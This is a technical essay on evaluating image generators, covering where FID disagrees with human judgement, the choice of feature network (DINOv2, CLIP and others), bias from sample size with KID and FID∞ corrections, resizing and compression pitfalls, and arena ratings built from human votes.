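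On CIFAR-10, where images are tiny and the generators ranged from terrible to excellent, FID followed the human error rate closely. On the other three datasets, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human judgement and any common measure based on Inception. Some of the individual comparisons are striking. FD-DINOv2 in this table is the Fréchet distance computed on features of DINOv2, the network they ended up recommending:

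| Dataset and generator | Type | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet, LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 112 | 30.9% |
| ImageNet, ADM | diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6% |
| Bedrooms, Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14.2% |
| Bedrooms, iDDPM | diffusion | 4.54 | 166 | 29.7% |
| Bedrooms, ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 60 | 38.7% |

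Projected GAN and ADM have almost the same FID on bedrooms, but people misjudged nearly three times as many images when tested on ADM. Their FD-DINOv2 scores differ by a factor of ten. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than every other type of generator, but FID often ranked them below GANs. On faces, there was no significant difference between GANs and diffusion, but the comparison included only one diffusion model.

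The figures support the phrase "unfair treatment of diffusion models" in the paper's full title, but the explanation may have less to do with diffusion than with ImageNet. Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL both use networks pretrained on ImageNet in their discriminators, which is the situation Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warned about. On bedrooms, the correlation between FID and human error rate is −0.13 for all eight generators, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and −0.63 without the two projected GANs. On faces, leaving out Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL changes it from −0.24 to −0.69, if one also ignores a very poor outlier. On ImageNet, leaving out StyleGAN-XL only changes it from −0.03 to −0.26, again without one outlier. These figures are rough, since only six generators remain for bedrooms and faces, but they suggest that pretrained discriminators account for much of FID's failure on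 those two datasets, though not on ImageNet.

### Nine feature networks compared

Stein and colleagues repeated the calculations with eight other networks. They differ mainly in what they learned to do:

| Network | What it learned to do | What dominates its heatmaps | Fréchet distance and human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Name 1,000 ImageNet classes | One object | Agree only on CIFAR-10 |
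| ConvNeXt | Name classes from a larger version of ImageNet | One object | Agree poorly |
| SwAV | Group different views of ImageNet photographs, without labels | Much the same as for classifiers | Agree relatively poorly |
| SimCLRv2 | Recognise two altered copies of one image | Often misses important features | Agree poorly |
| CLIP (large version) | Match images with captions | A few main objects | Agree far better than with Inception |
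| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | Textures and shapes | Agree far better than with Inception |
| DINOv2 | Give matching features to different views of an image | Main objects and overall structure | Agree far better than with Inception |
| DreamSim | Imitate human judgements of similarity | Not examined | Agree far better, except on ImageNet |

The ninth network, data2vec, learned in a similar way to MAE and also had heatmaps dominated by textures and shapes.

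ConvNeXt is a newer network than Inception and learned from more images and classes, yet it had the same weakness. So the problem seems to be training on classification rather than Inception's age. But removing the labels isn't enough. SwAV and MAE both learned from ImageNet without them, and only MAE's features gave distances that agreed well with people's judgments. Network size also matters, since smaller versions of CLIP did clearly worse than the large one on ImageNet.

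The heatmaps are part of the reason to choose DINOv2 over CLIP or MAE, even though all three agree with people. DINOv2 responded to the main objects without ignoring the rest of the picture, which Stein and colleagues considered closest to what an evaluator should do. This judgement is based on a few example images, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone.

A better reason is that the network's features also have to reflect diversity. Stein and colleagues compared two sets of ImageNet pictures from the same diffusion model, DiT, one made with a much higher guidance scale and visibly less varied. When diversity was measured over each whole set, the less varied set scored as more diverse with CLIP and MAE features. Only DINOv2, SimCLRv2 and ConvNeXt gave the correct order, and SimCLRv2 and ConvNeXt had already failed to follow human judgement. MAE was particularly unsuited to measuring diversity,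 since by its features 50,000 real photographs had about the variety of 1.15 distinct images.

The large version of DINOv2 ranked ImageNet generators in almost the same order as the giant version, but took about 15 minutes for 50,000 images on a single graphics card, compared with 85 for the giant version.

Stein and colleagues wrote that DINOv2 "solves the discrepancy with human evaluators". Their published tables support this for two of the three larger datasets:

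| Dataset | Generators | Correlation of FID with human error rate | Correlation of FD-DINOv2 with human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| Faces | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

The positive correlation on ImageNet is due to the strongly guided version of DiT, which people found very convincing but FID ranked last. Without it, the correlation is about zero. On faces, FID's apparent advantage over FD-DINOv2 depends on a single variational autoencoder (an older kind of generator) that got terrible results from both human judges and FID. Without it, the correlations are −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for FD-DINOv2, so neither is much use for ranking the other generators.

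Some of FD-DINOv2's advantage over FID may also come from being new, and that part would shrink once developers began to optimise for FD-DINOv2. Stein and colleagues used each generator at the checkpoint and settings with its lowest FID, and the generators' developers had been competing on FID for years. In 2023, nobody had yet had much opportunity to tune a generator for FD-DINOv2.

### Is FID penalising a lack of diversity?

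The human error rate measures only fidelity, because participants saw one image at a time and could not notice when a generator kept producing the same few scenes. FID also depends on diversity. If diffusion models made realistic but repetitive images, ranking them below GANs could be correct, and the disagreement between FID and human judgments would not be a flaw.

Stein and colleagues replied by measuring diversity separately, with the Vendi score. To compute it, one takes n images, measures the similarity of every pair, and puts the results in an n-by-n matrix K, in which each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

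$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

One can read this as the effective number of different images. It is 1 if all n images are the same and n if no two have anything in common. Stein and colleagues computed it separately for each ImageNet class, using 100 images per class. A score for the whole set mostly reflects how different the classes are, and strong guidance can even increase those differences.

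The diversity scores are good evidence against the objection that FID simply rewarded GANs for variety. GigaGAN had a good FID of 4.16, but it was much further from the diversity of the real photographs than most diffusion models were. LDM had a slightly worse FID of 4.29, although participants misjudged 30.9% of the images in its test and only 21.2% in GigaGAN's. However, the diversity scores were computed with DINOv2 features, so they aren't entirely independent of the network they are used to defend.

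The two versions of DiT are a more difficult case:

| DiT on ImageNet | Guidance scale 1.5 | Guidance scale 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Vendi score per class (real photographs: 15.9) | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| FID | 2.80 | 17.24 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 79 | 99 |

Strong guidance makes individual images more convincing but removes more than half of the variety within each class. The Vendi score falls with every network Stein and colleagues tried, including Inception, so this loss doesn't depend on DINOv2. Both FID and FD-DINOv2 get worse, as they should, but FID rises to six times its previous value while FD-DINOv2 rises by only a quarter. The strongly guided version still ranks second among all 11 generators by FD-DINOv2. Stein and colleagues acknowledged that FD-DINOv2 emphasizes fidelity more than diversity.

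So their reply counts against the claim that diversity explains the high ranking of GANs, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 balances fidelity and diversity correctly. Choosing a network because it agrees with the human error rate tends to favour networks that put little weight on diversity, since the human error rate doesn't measure diversity. Someone who wants a generator to cover all the variety in the data could reasonably prefer FID's score for the strongly guided version.

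The study also tested whether participants might have mistaken unusual images for fake ones, which would put diverse generators at a disadvantage. Each real photograph had been judged by 13 people on average, and on ImageNet and faces they didn't reject rare photographs more often. On bedrooms there was a weak correlation of about 0.1 between rarity and rejection, which mostly disappeared after removing the 6% of "real" images that people most often called fake. Some of those images turned out to be computer renderings.

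A generator may also achieve a good distance by copying training images. Stein and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced pixel-level copies, but they found no conclusive evidence of such copies on the three larger datasets. The best scores on those larger datasets probably don't come from straightforward memorisation, although the search wasn't designed to detect images assembled from pieces of several photographs.

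### Faces, hats and other domains

DINOv2's weak result on faces suggests that no general-purpose network is best for every kind of image. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, studied faces in more detail with six feature networks. Three were trained on general images: Inception, SwAV and a small version of CLIP. The other three were trained on faces. One classified race, age and gender, one was a version of SwAV trained on FFHQ, and one recognised individual people.

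They began with 1,427 generated faces that had short hair, light skin and no hats or glasses. For each of 12 attributes, they edited every face to add or change that attribute while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They could then build pairs of image sets that differed in, say, the share of people with hats, from 0% to 100%, and plot how the Fréchet distance grew. The edits weren't perfect; adding glasses, for example, also made the skin more wrinkled, because older people wear glasses more often.

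With Inception and SwAV, hats increased the distance more than any other attribute, while wrinkles, frowns and face shape had little effect. The gender classifier gave a lot of weight to hair length, which makes sense given its task. In a second experiment, real photographs were blurred one region at a time. Blurring the eyes hardly affected the distance with Inception or SwAV, although people look at eyes more than almost anything else in a face. The small CLIP network responded to blur in every region tested.

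The choice of network could also reverse a ranking:

| Fréchet distance on faces | StyleGAN2 | LDM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| CLIP | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| SwAV | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Race, age and gender classifier | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| SwAV trained on faces | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Face recognition | 17.8 | 6.9 |

StyleGAN2 scores better than LDM on five networks but clearly worse on the sixth, which identifies individuals. Kabra and Balakrishnan suspect that LDM produces a wider range of people, which would affect the score on this network much more than on the others. This may also help explain the results of Stein and colleagues. Their participants found a version of StyleGAN2 slightly more realistic than LDM on faces, with error rates of 21.5% for StyleGAN2 and 18.6% for LDM. FD-DINOv2 ranked LDM first of nine generators, with a score of 227, and StyleGAN2 eighth, with 515. If LDM does cover more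 of the variety of human faces, that ranking isn't necessarily wrong.

Other evidence from faces is more anecdotal. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, compared large face images from three generators by eye and found bead-like patterns on the skin in StyleGAN3's images. Walton preferred StyleNAT's images, even though their FID was worse than StyleGAN3's (4.17 compared with 2.79). But Walton is one of StyleNAT's developers and knew which generator had made each image.

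For datasets other than ImageNet, Morozov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation*, had already argued for networks trained without labels. They found that features from these networks transfer better to new kinds of images and rank GANs more sensibly, while features from classifiers can be misleading. The later results of Stein and colleagues support using such networks, but not SwAV, which featured heavily in the 2021 paper. SwAV agreed relatively poorly with human judgments and, like Inception, gave too much weight to hats. Stein and colleagues tested DINOv2 only on photographs of recognisable objects, scenes and people, and left open whether it would work for medical or astronomical images.

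### Generators trained with DINOv2 features

Since 2023, researchers have started to report FD-DINOv2 alongside FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), for example, does so because it correlates better with human judgement, citing Stein and colleagues. DINOv2 has also become a popular aid for training generators. In representation alignment (REPA), a diffusion model also learns to make its internal features resemble those of DINOv2. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the training compares features from an early layer of the generator with DINOv2's features of the clean image, patch by patch, and that this helps the generator learn faster.

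A generator that has learned from DINOv2 might get an undeserved advantage on FD-DINOv2. Projected FastGAN had a similar advantage. It was trained with the help of a network trained on ImageNet, and its score was too favorable when another network trained on ImageNet was used to evaluate it.

The benefits of alignment also appear in ordinary FID, so they are not purely an artefact of this kind. *PixelDiT* (2025) reports results for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with and without alignment to DINOv2. After 80 passes through the training data, the FID was 2.36 with alignment and 6.58 without. After 160 passes, it was 1.97 with alignment and 4.33 without. Inception was not used in the alignment, so ordinary FID is not directly biased towards the aligned model. Still, it isn't a fully independent test. Stein and colleagues found that DINOv2 and Inception give largely the same ranking of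 ImageNet classes by diversity, which suggests that their features have a good deal in common.

Other experiments aligned the same generator with different networks and compared the FIDs. In *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025), standard alignment gave an FID of 9.61 with DINOv2, 9.41 with its successor DINOv3, 10.6 with CLIP and 11.0 with MoCo v3, another network trained without labels. For a text-to-image model, *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found the opposite order for CLIP and DINOv2, with FIDs of 4.42 and 4.67. Judged by FID, which uses Inception's features, DINOv2 is therefore a good network to align with but not an exceptional one.

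These figures all come from Inception, so they can't show whether FD-DINOv2 exaggerates the benefit. One could test this by computing Fréchet distances for each of these generators with several networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP. If every generator scored unusually well with the network that had helped to train it, the distances would be biased. Human error rates for the same generators would then show which distance agreed better with human judgement. *REPA-G* (2026) makes a related comparison for single images. It uses an existing picture to guide generators trained with and without alignment, and measures how well the results match that picture according to DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and two other networks. But matching a given picture is a different task from producing a realistic and varied set of images.

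Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommended that anyone who uses ImageNet pretraining should confirm an improvement in FID with a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet. Similarly, if a generator trained with DINOv2 features leads on FD-DINOv2, the lead is more convincing when it also appears with a network that wasn't used to train the generator.

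## Sample size and image processing: why one generator gets several FID scores

Two people can score the same generator with the same Inception network and still get different FIDs. They may have generated different numbers of images, shrunk them with different software, or saved them in different file formats. Some of these choices change the score by more than the gap between competing generators.

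### Why a small sample raises the score

FID measures the distance between two distributions, but in practice we estimate it from samples. Suppose both samples come from the same distribution, so the true distance is 0. Their means and covariances will still differ slightly by chance, and any difference makes the estimate greater than 0. Since the estimate can never be below 0, it is too high on average.

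The contribution of the generated sample's mean is easy to work out. The average of N independent values of a feature has a variance of 1/N times that feature's own variance. Adding this up over all features gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mu_r - \hat\mu_g|^2 = |\mu_r - \mu_g|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{N}$$

where the hat marks the estimate from N images.

Estimating the covariance from a finite sample also raises the score, because the Fréchet formula takes a square root. Suppose the true variance of a feature is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its square root is 0.71 or 1.22, which averages 0.97, so the estimated standard deviation is too small on average. For one Gaussian feature, this adds about σrσg/(2N) to the distance.

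The 2,048 features also form about 2.1 million pairs, and every pair will be slightly correlated by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out the total bias for Gaussian features and a known reference distribution. It is Tr(Σg)/N plus the average of another squared distance, which can't be negative. Their expansion implies that the covariance would add about 512 times as much bias as the mean if all the features were independent and had the same variance in both sets.

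A covariance matrix from N images has a rank of at most N − 1. With fewer than 2,049 images, the sample doesn't vary at all in some directions of feature space, even if the generator's output does. Costa and colleagues selected generators by FID using 2,048 images, one fewer than the minimum needed to avoid this.

For large N, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/N:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID} + \frac{K}{N}$$

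The CIFAR-10 measurements in *What FID Hides* fit this well. The FID between two sets of real images fell from 19.5 to 1.99 when the sets were ten times larger. Based on the earlier estimate of the total variance, the difference between the sets' means accounts for only about 0.15 of the 19.5.

### KID and why FID has no unbiased estimator

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland et al., 2018) showed that no method of estimating FID from a fixed number of images is unbiased for all distributions, so the problem isn't limited to the usual calculation.

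Suppose a feature is 1 in a share p of the generated images and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A particular sample with k ones among its N images has probability p^k(1 − p)^(N−k), so the average of any score computed from the sample is a polynomial in p. The true FID contains the square root, and no polynomial equals √(p(1 − p)) for every p, so no such score has an average equal to the true FID for every p.

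Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), avoids the square root. It is the squared MMD between Inception features, with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{2048} + 1\right)^3$$

The average similarity within each set covers only pairs of different images. Including each image's similarity to itself would make the sets look too uniform and bias the result upwards. Without those pairs, every term has the right expected value, and the estimate can be slightly negative when the two distributions are the same.

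Bińkowski and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 training and test images. KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. That FID is higher than expected from the figures in *What FID Hides*, so the two calculations must have differed in more than sample size. With 25,000 images, real bedroom photographs had an FID of 2.49 and real celebrity faces 2.25, while KID was 0.000 for both.

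KID still varies from sample to sample, and Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, suggest that few people adopted it because of its relatively high variance. KID also shares the weaknesses of Inception's features, as the comparison of the two versions of Muse showed. But the kernel approach is still used with other features. *M3-Score* (2026), a measure for generated radiology images, uses an unbiased MMD with Gaussian kernels of several widths, then replaces negative values with zero, which reintroduces a very small upward bias.

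### When the bias changes the ranking

If every generator had the same K, using the same number of images for all of them would be enough for a fair ranking. Chong and Forsyth pointed out that K depends on the generator. Take two invented generators, A with a score of 10 + 20,000/N and B with a score of 11 + 5,000/N:

| Images generated | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.0 | 12.0 | B |
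| 10,000 | 12.0 | 11.5 | B |
| 15,000 | 11.3 | 11.3 | Tie |
| 50,000 | 10.4 | 11.1 | A |
| No limit | 10.0 | 11.0 | A |

A is really the better generator by FID, but anyone who uses 10,000 images will conclude the opposite, however often they repeat the test.

Chong and Forsyth trained two DCGANs with identical architectures and found that their FID ranking changed with the number of samples. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 features in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong ranking.

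Small samples can favor a generator with poor diversity. In the one-feature formula, the bias is proportional to σg, so a generator whose images vary half as much has half the bias. This helps to explain why shrinking the variety of 2,500 real images by a tenth slightly improved their FID. The bias fell by more than the true distance rose.

Chong and Forsyth advise against comparing generators by FID at any finite N. I think this is too strict, at least for good generators of the same kind of image. Their plots show very different values of K, but mostly for generators trained on different datasets. For seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image in successive parts), Chen and colleagues compared the FID from small samples with a bias-corrected estimate from 300,000 images. The average error was 3.59 with 10,000 images and 0.63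 with 50,000, but its standard deviation across the seven generators was only 0.13 and 0.03. The bias was therefore large but nearly the same for all of them.

The table compares their corrected scores with the published FIDs:

| Generator | Resolution | Published FID | Corrected FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO/EDM2-S (diffusion) | 64 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 64 | 1.51 | 1.94 |
| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | 256 | 1.73 | 1.13 |
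| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 256 | 2.30 | 1.58 |
| DDO/EDM2-L (diffusion) | 512 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 512 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| VAR-d36 (autoregressive) | 512 | 2.63 | 1.96 |

The correction keeps the generators in the same order at each resolution but changes their scores a lot. About two thirds of DDO/EDM2-S's published score seems to have been bias. Only StyleGAN-XL at 64 by 64 pixels has a corrected score higher than its published one. Removing an upward bias can only lower a score, so the two calculations probably differed in some other way too.

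Differences in bias of a few hundredths of a point are also too small to explain why FID and human judgments differed on Projected GAN and iDDPM, whose FID scores on bedrooms were 2.31 points apart.

Other feature networks don't remove the bias either. With DINOv2 features, the average error across the same seven generators was 40.6 at 10,000 images and 6.9 at 50,000. DDO/EDM2-L has a corrected FD-DINOv2 of 39.9, so the average error at 10,000 images would roughly double its score.

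### A stable score can still be wrong

Repeating the calculation with new images won't reveal the bias. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times for each of several generators, using 50,000 images each time. StyleGAN scored 4.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and BigGAN scored 9.94 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Bińkowski and colleagues warned that someone might mistake such consistent results for the true values.

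Skill ratings have almost the opposite problem. In the earlier example of a player with 60 wins in 100 matches, the rating lead had a standard error of 35 points, but its systematic error is less than one point. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore visible in the spread of the results, and it shrinks as matches accumulate. With 10,000 matches, the standard error would be 3.5 points. (More matches don't correct for a biased choice of judges, of course.)

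### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

The bias is roughly K/N, so one can estimate it by computing FID at several sample sizes. The invented generator A scored 12.0 with 10,000 images and 10.4 with 50,000. If these scores are plotted against 1/N, the straight line through them reaches (5 × 10.4 − 12.0)/4 = 10 at 1/N = 0, which is A's true score. The same calculation for B gives 11.

Chong and Forsyth's version, called FID∞, uses more points to reduce the noise:

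1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, draw a random subset of the features and compute its FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores against 1/N, and read off its value at 1/N = 0.

The true FID for an infinite number of images is unknown, so they tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000. The predictions were very close. They also found that the scores varied less when the generator's random inputs were spread evenly (a Sobol sequence) instead of being drawn independently. For BigGAN, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.056 to 0.042.

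Chen and colleagues developed two further methods. VALE₂ also removes the part of the bias proportional to 1/N², and gives less weight to the noisier scores. RTD uses some of the images for a rough estimate of the covariance and the rest to correct it. These are the average errors for the seven ImageNet generators:

| Images generated | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
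| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

VALE₂ with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000, which saves a lot of computing time when generation is slow. RTD is the most accurate with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000, because its rough covariance estimate then uses only 6,000 images. The errors are relative to RTD's own estimate from 300,000 images, which might favour it slightly, but RTD was also the most accurate at 50,000 when the reference value came from FID∞ or ordinary FID.

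Extrapolation can also overshoot. In an artificial test with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5. The ordinary estimate was 37.9, the straight-line extrapolation was −9.1, and RTD gave 4.9. The overshoot is obvious here because a distance can't be negative, but a smaller one would be easy to miss.

### Resizing

Inception was trained on images of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID programs first resize every image to that size. The more the software shrinks an image, the wider the area it should average over to compute each new pixel. Otherwise fine details such as hair turn into jagged edges and false patterns, an effect called aliasing.

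Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the image library PIL does this correctly, while the resizing in the usual PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID doesn't. They took face photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, shrank them with PIL's bicubic method, and compared them with the same photographs shrunk in other ways. Every FID should have been close to 0. They also repeated the test with StyleGAN2's images in place of the second set:

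| Resizing of the second set | Same real photographs | StyleGAN2 images |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Keeping only the nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Real photographs resized with PyTorch therefore scored worse than StyleGAN2's images resized with PIL. Such a mismatch can easily happen when one group publishes the means and covariances of the reference set and another computes the features of generated images with different software. Recent methods at the time usually differed by less than 1 FID point on these faces.

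Resizing both sets with the same poor method is safer, but it still changes the score. StyleGAN2's FID was 2.75 when PyTorch resized both sets and 2.98 when PIL did. On MetFaces, a set of faces from artworks, it was 57.5 with PyTorch and 65.3 with PIL. The lower scores don't mean that the images are better. Parmar and colleagues think correct resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between the two sets.

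Resizing the training images also affects FID, and researchers often shrink a dataset to save computing time. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces reduced to 256 by 256 pixels in different ways. The average FID was 6.21 with PIL's bicubic method and 4.82 with nearest-neighbor resizing, even though nearest-neighbor resizing puts visible flaws into the training images. They suspect that the properly reduced photographs contain more detail, which makes them harder to imitate.

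The choice of resizing method can also change which model scores best. When Parmar and colleagues compared checkpoints of a model that turns horses into zebras, the best-scoring checkpoint depended on the resizing method. Switching to KID doesn't solve this, because its values shifted in much the same way.

### File compression

JPEG compression discards details that people hardly notice, but losing them still changes Inception's features. Parmar and colleagues saved real face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21, seven times the usual score for faces generated by StyleGAN2 (lower is better).

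Compression can also improve a score. The church photographs in the LSUN dataset are JPEG files, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them learned to reproduce only some of the compression artifacts. Its FID was 4.00 when its images were saved in a lossless format, and 3.48 when the same images were saved as JPEG files at quality 87. A developer could report this as an improvement without changing the generator.

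### The choice of reference images

Researchers also use different reference sets. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images. Bińkowski and colleagues used the 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10, and for bedrooms and faces they used 25,000 images from the dataset.

A small reference set has its own sampling error, which doesn't go away when the generator produces more images. The Fréchet formula is symmetric in the two sets, so based on the ImageNet figures above, using 10,000 reference images would add roughly 3.6 points for a good generator. FID∞ doesn't remove this error because it varies only the number of generated images.

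Using the training images as the reference gives a larger and more stable set than using test images, but it rewards copying slightly more. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but scores computed against different sets shouldn't be compared.

### What must match before comparing two FIDs

Two FID scores are comparable only if all of the following are the same:

- the feature network, including its trained weights
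- the reference images, their number and their resolution
- the number of generated images, or the method of correcting for it
- the resizing method, both for the reference images and for the generated ones
- the file format and compression of each set

The generator's own settings, such as the guidance scale, should be reported too. They may differ if the purpose is to compare settings.

Published scores often don't come with all this information, so it is safer to score every generator with the same program. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, which standardizes the resizing method and includes ready-made reference statistics. *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated microscope images of tissue, matches the sample size of each comparison to that of its reference. Borji recommends using more than 50,000 images in most cases.

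Even then, a gap of about 0.1 between two generators could easily be due to chance if each score has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06, as in Chong and Forsyth's tests. Claims about a training method need a larger gap, because retraining the same model also changes its score. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version of the faces, the scores varied by about 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs.

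## Ratings from human votes compared with FID

An arena resembles the tournaments of Olsson and colleagues, except that the judges are people and the generators compete directly with each other. A voter picks one of two images made from the same prompt, and the website turns many such votes into ratings. These ratings measure human preference rather than the human error rate, since voters are not asked whether an image looks real.

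Several studies have compared human judgements with FID. The two disagree in most of these studies and are almost exactly opposed in one. But each study covered only a few generators, and much of the disagreement may come from the guidance scale and the choice of reference images.

### How an arena turns votes into ratings

The website Arena (formerly LMArena) lets anyone vote. Arena's *How It Works* and Arena's *FAQ* describe the following steps:

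1. The user types a prompt and selects images as the output.
2. Two models generate an image each, without their names.
3. The user votes for one of the images.
4. The website reveals the names and draws a new pair of models.

Users can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't affect the ratings.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, using logistic regression. For each vote, the input is +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all others. New and leading models may appear more often than others, so Arena reweights the votes to compensate, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes.

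Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the 95% interval for a model's rating after n votes is about ±681/√n points, so it is still ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±7 after 9,000. The leader on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had 8,871 votes and an interval of ±7, which matches the formula. Another model had 649,795 votes and an interval of ±3, although the formula gives less than ±1. This is probably because its opponents' ratings were uncertain too, and extra votes for one model can't fully remove that uncertainty.

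The board therefore also shows a range of possible ranks for each model. In December 2025, only 8 points separated fifth place from ninth, and the model in ninth place could have been anywhere from fifth to twelfth.

The company Artificial Analysis uses screened evaluators in its arena instead of casual visitors, and prompts written for the purpose instead of the voters' own, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompts are in English and cover ten uses, such as advertising and interface design, combined with nine abilities, such as drawing hands or rendering text. Evaluators see short hints about what to look for and must spend a minimum time on each image before voting.

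Artificial Analysis also replaces some prompts every month. It flags a prompt for removal if the higher-rated model wins on it no more often than chance. This makes each vote more informative, but it favours prompts on which higher-rated models tend to win, so the rating gaps may be larger than on ordinary requests.

The company calculates its confidence intervals as if every vote were independent. It acknowledges that the intervals may be slightly too narrow, because votes by the same person or on the same prompt can be correlated.

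### The leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists 165 models, the newest of them from September 2026. Arena (2026) lists 88 models in its art category, with 953,510 votes by November 29. These are some of the models that appear on both:

| Model | Artificial Analysis, all prompts | Arena, art prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 ± 9 | 1422 |
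| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1189 ± 9 | 1391 |
| GPT Image 2 | 1171 ± 9 | 1375 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 ± 10 | 1333 |
| Muse Image | 1112 ± 10 | 1253 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1103 ± 8 | 1276 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 1079 ± 8 | 1258 |

The two scales have different zero points, so only the order and the gaps are comparable. (Artificial Analysis fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000, so its interval is ±0.) The order is the same on both boards except for Muse Image. This is reassuring because the boards used different voters and prompts, and different quality settings for some models.

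Small leads mean little in practice. Sunburst's 6-point lead over Flare on the first board corresponds to winning 51% of their comparisons.

At least one large developer, Microsoft AI, now announces its models by their arena rank. *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons with it. The benchmark section of *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* also reports arena scores and win rates. Two announcements by one company don't show that the industry has abandoned FID, and researchers who study training methods still use it, as in the recent experiments on representation alignment.

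### Opposite verdicts on the guidance scale

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) reports the most striking result against FID, a correlation of −0.900 between FID and human judgement, where +1 would mean perfect agreement.

Kirstain and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, which gave nine settings. Each setting was used to generate an image for each of the same 100 captions, drawn at random from MS-COCO. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, whom the researchers call experts, ranked the nine images for each caption, with ties allowed. The rankings imply a winner for each pair of images that isn't tied, and so a win rate for each setting.

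FID can't score a single image, so the setting with the lower FID counted as the winner of every comparison between two settings. The resulting win rates reflect only the order of the nine FIDs, not how far apart they are.

Kirstain and colleagues had expected a correlation near zero, because FID does not use the prompt. They suspect the guidance scale explains the negative correlation. Stronger guidance tends to make images more vivid, which people usually like. It also makes the images less similar to the photographs in MS-COCO, which raises the FID.

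This explanation is plausible. The researchers also ran a website where people generated images from their own prompts and chose between them. Users usually preferred images from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 9 to those at 3. Ho and Salimans had already found that FID gets much worse under strong guidance.

If the explanation is correct, however, the −0.900 says surprisingly little about whether FID can rank different models. With nine items, the rank correlation is

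$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{120}$$

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people always rank scale 9 above 6 and 6 above 3, while FID gives the reverse order. Suppose also that FID and people agree perfectly on which of the three models is best at each scale. The three settings with scale 6 then have the same rank both times, and the other six are each off by six places. The sum is 6 × 36 = 216, and the correlation is −0.8.

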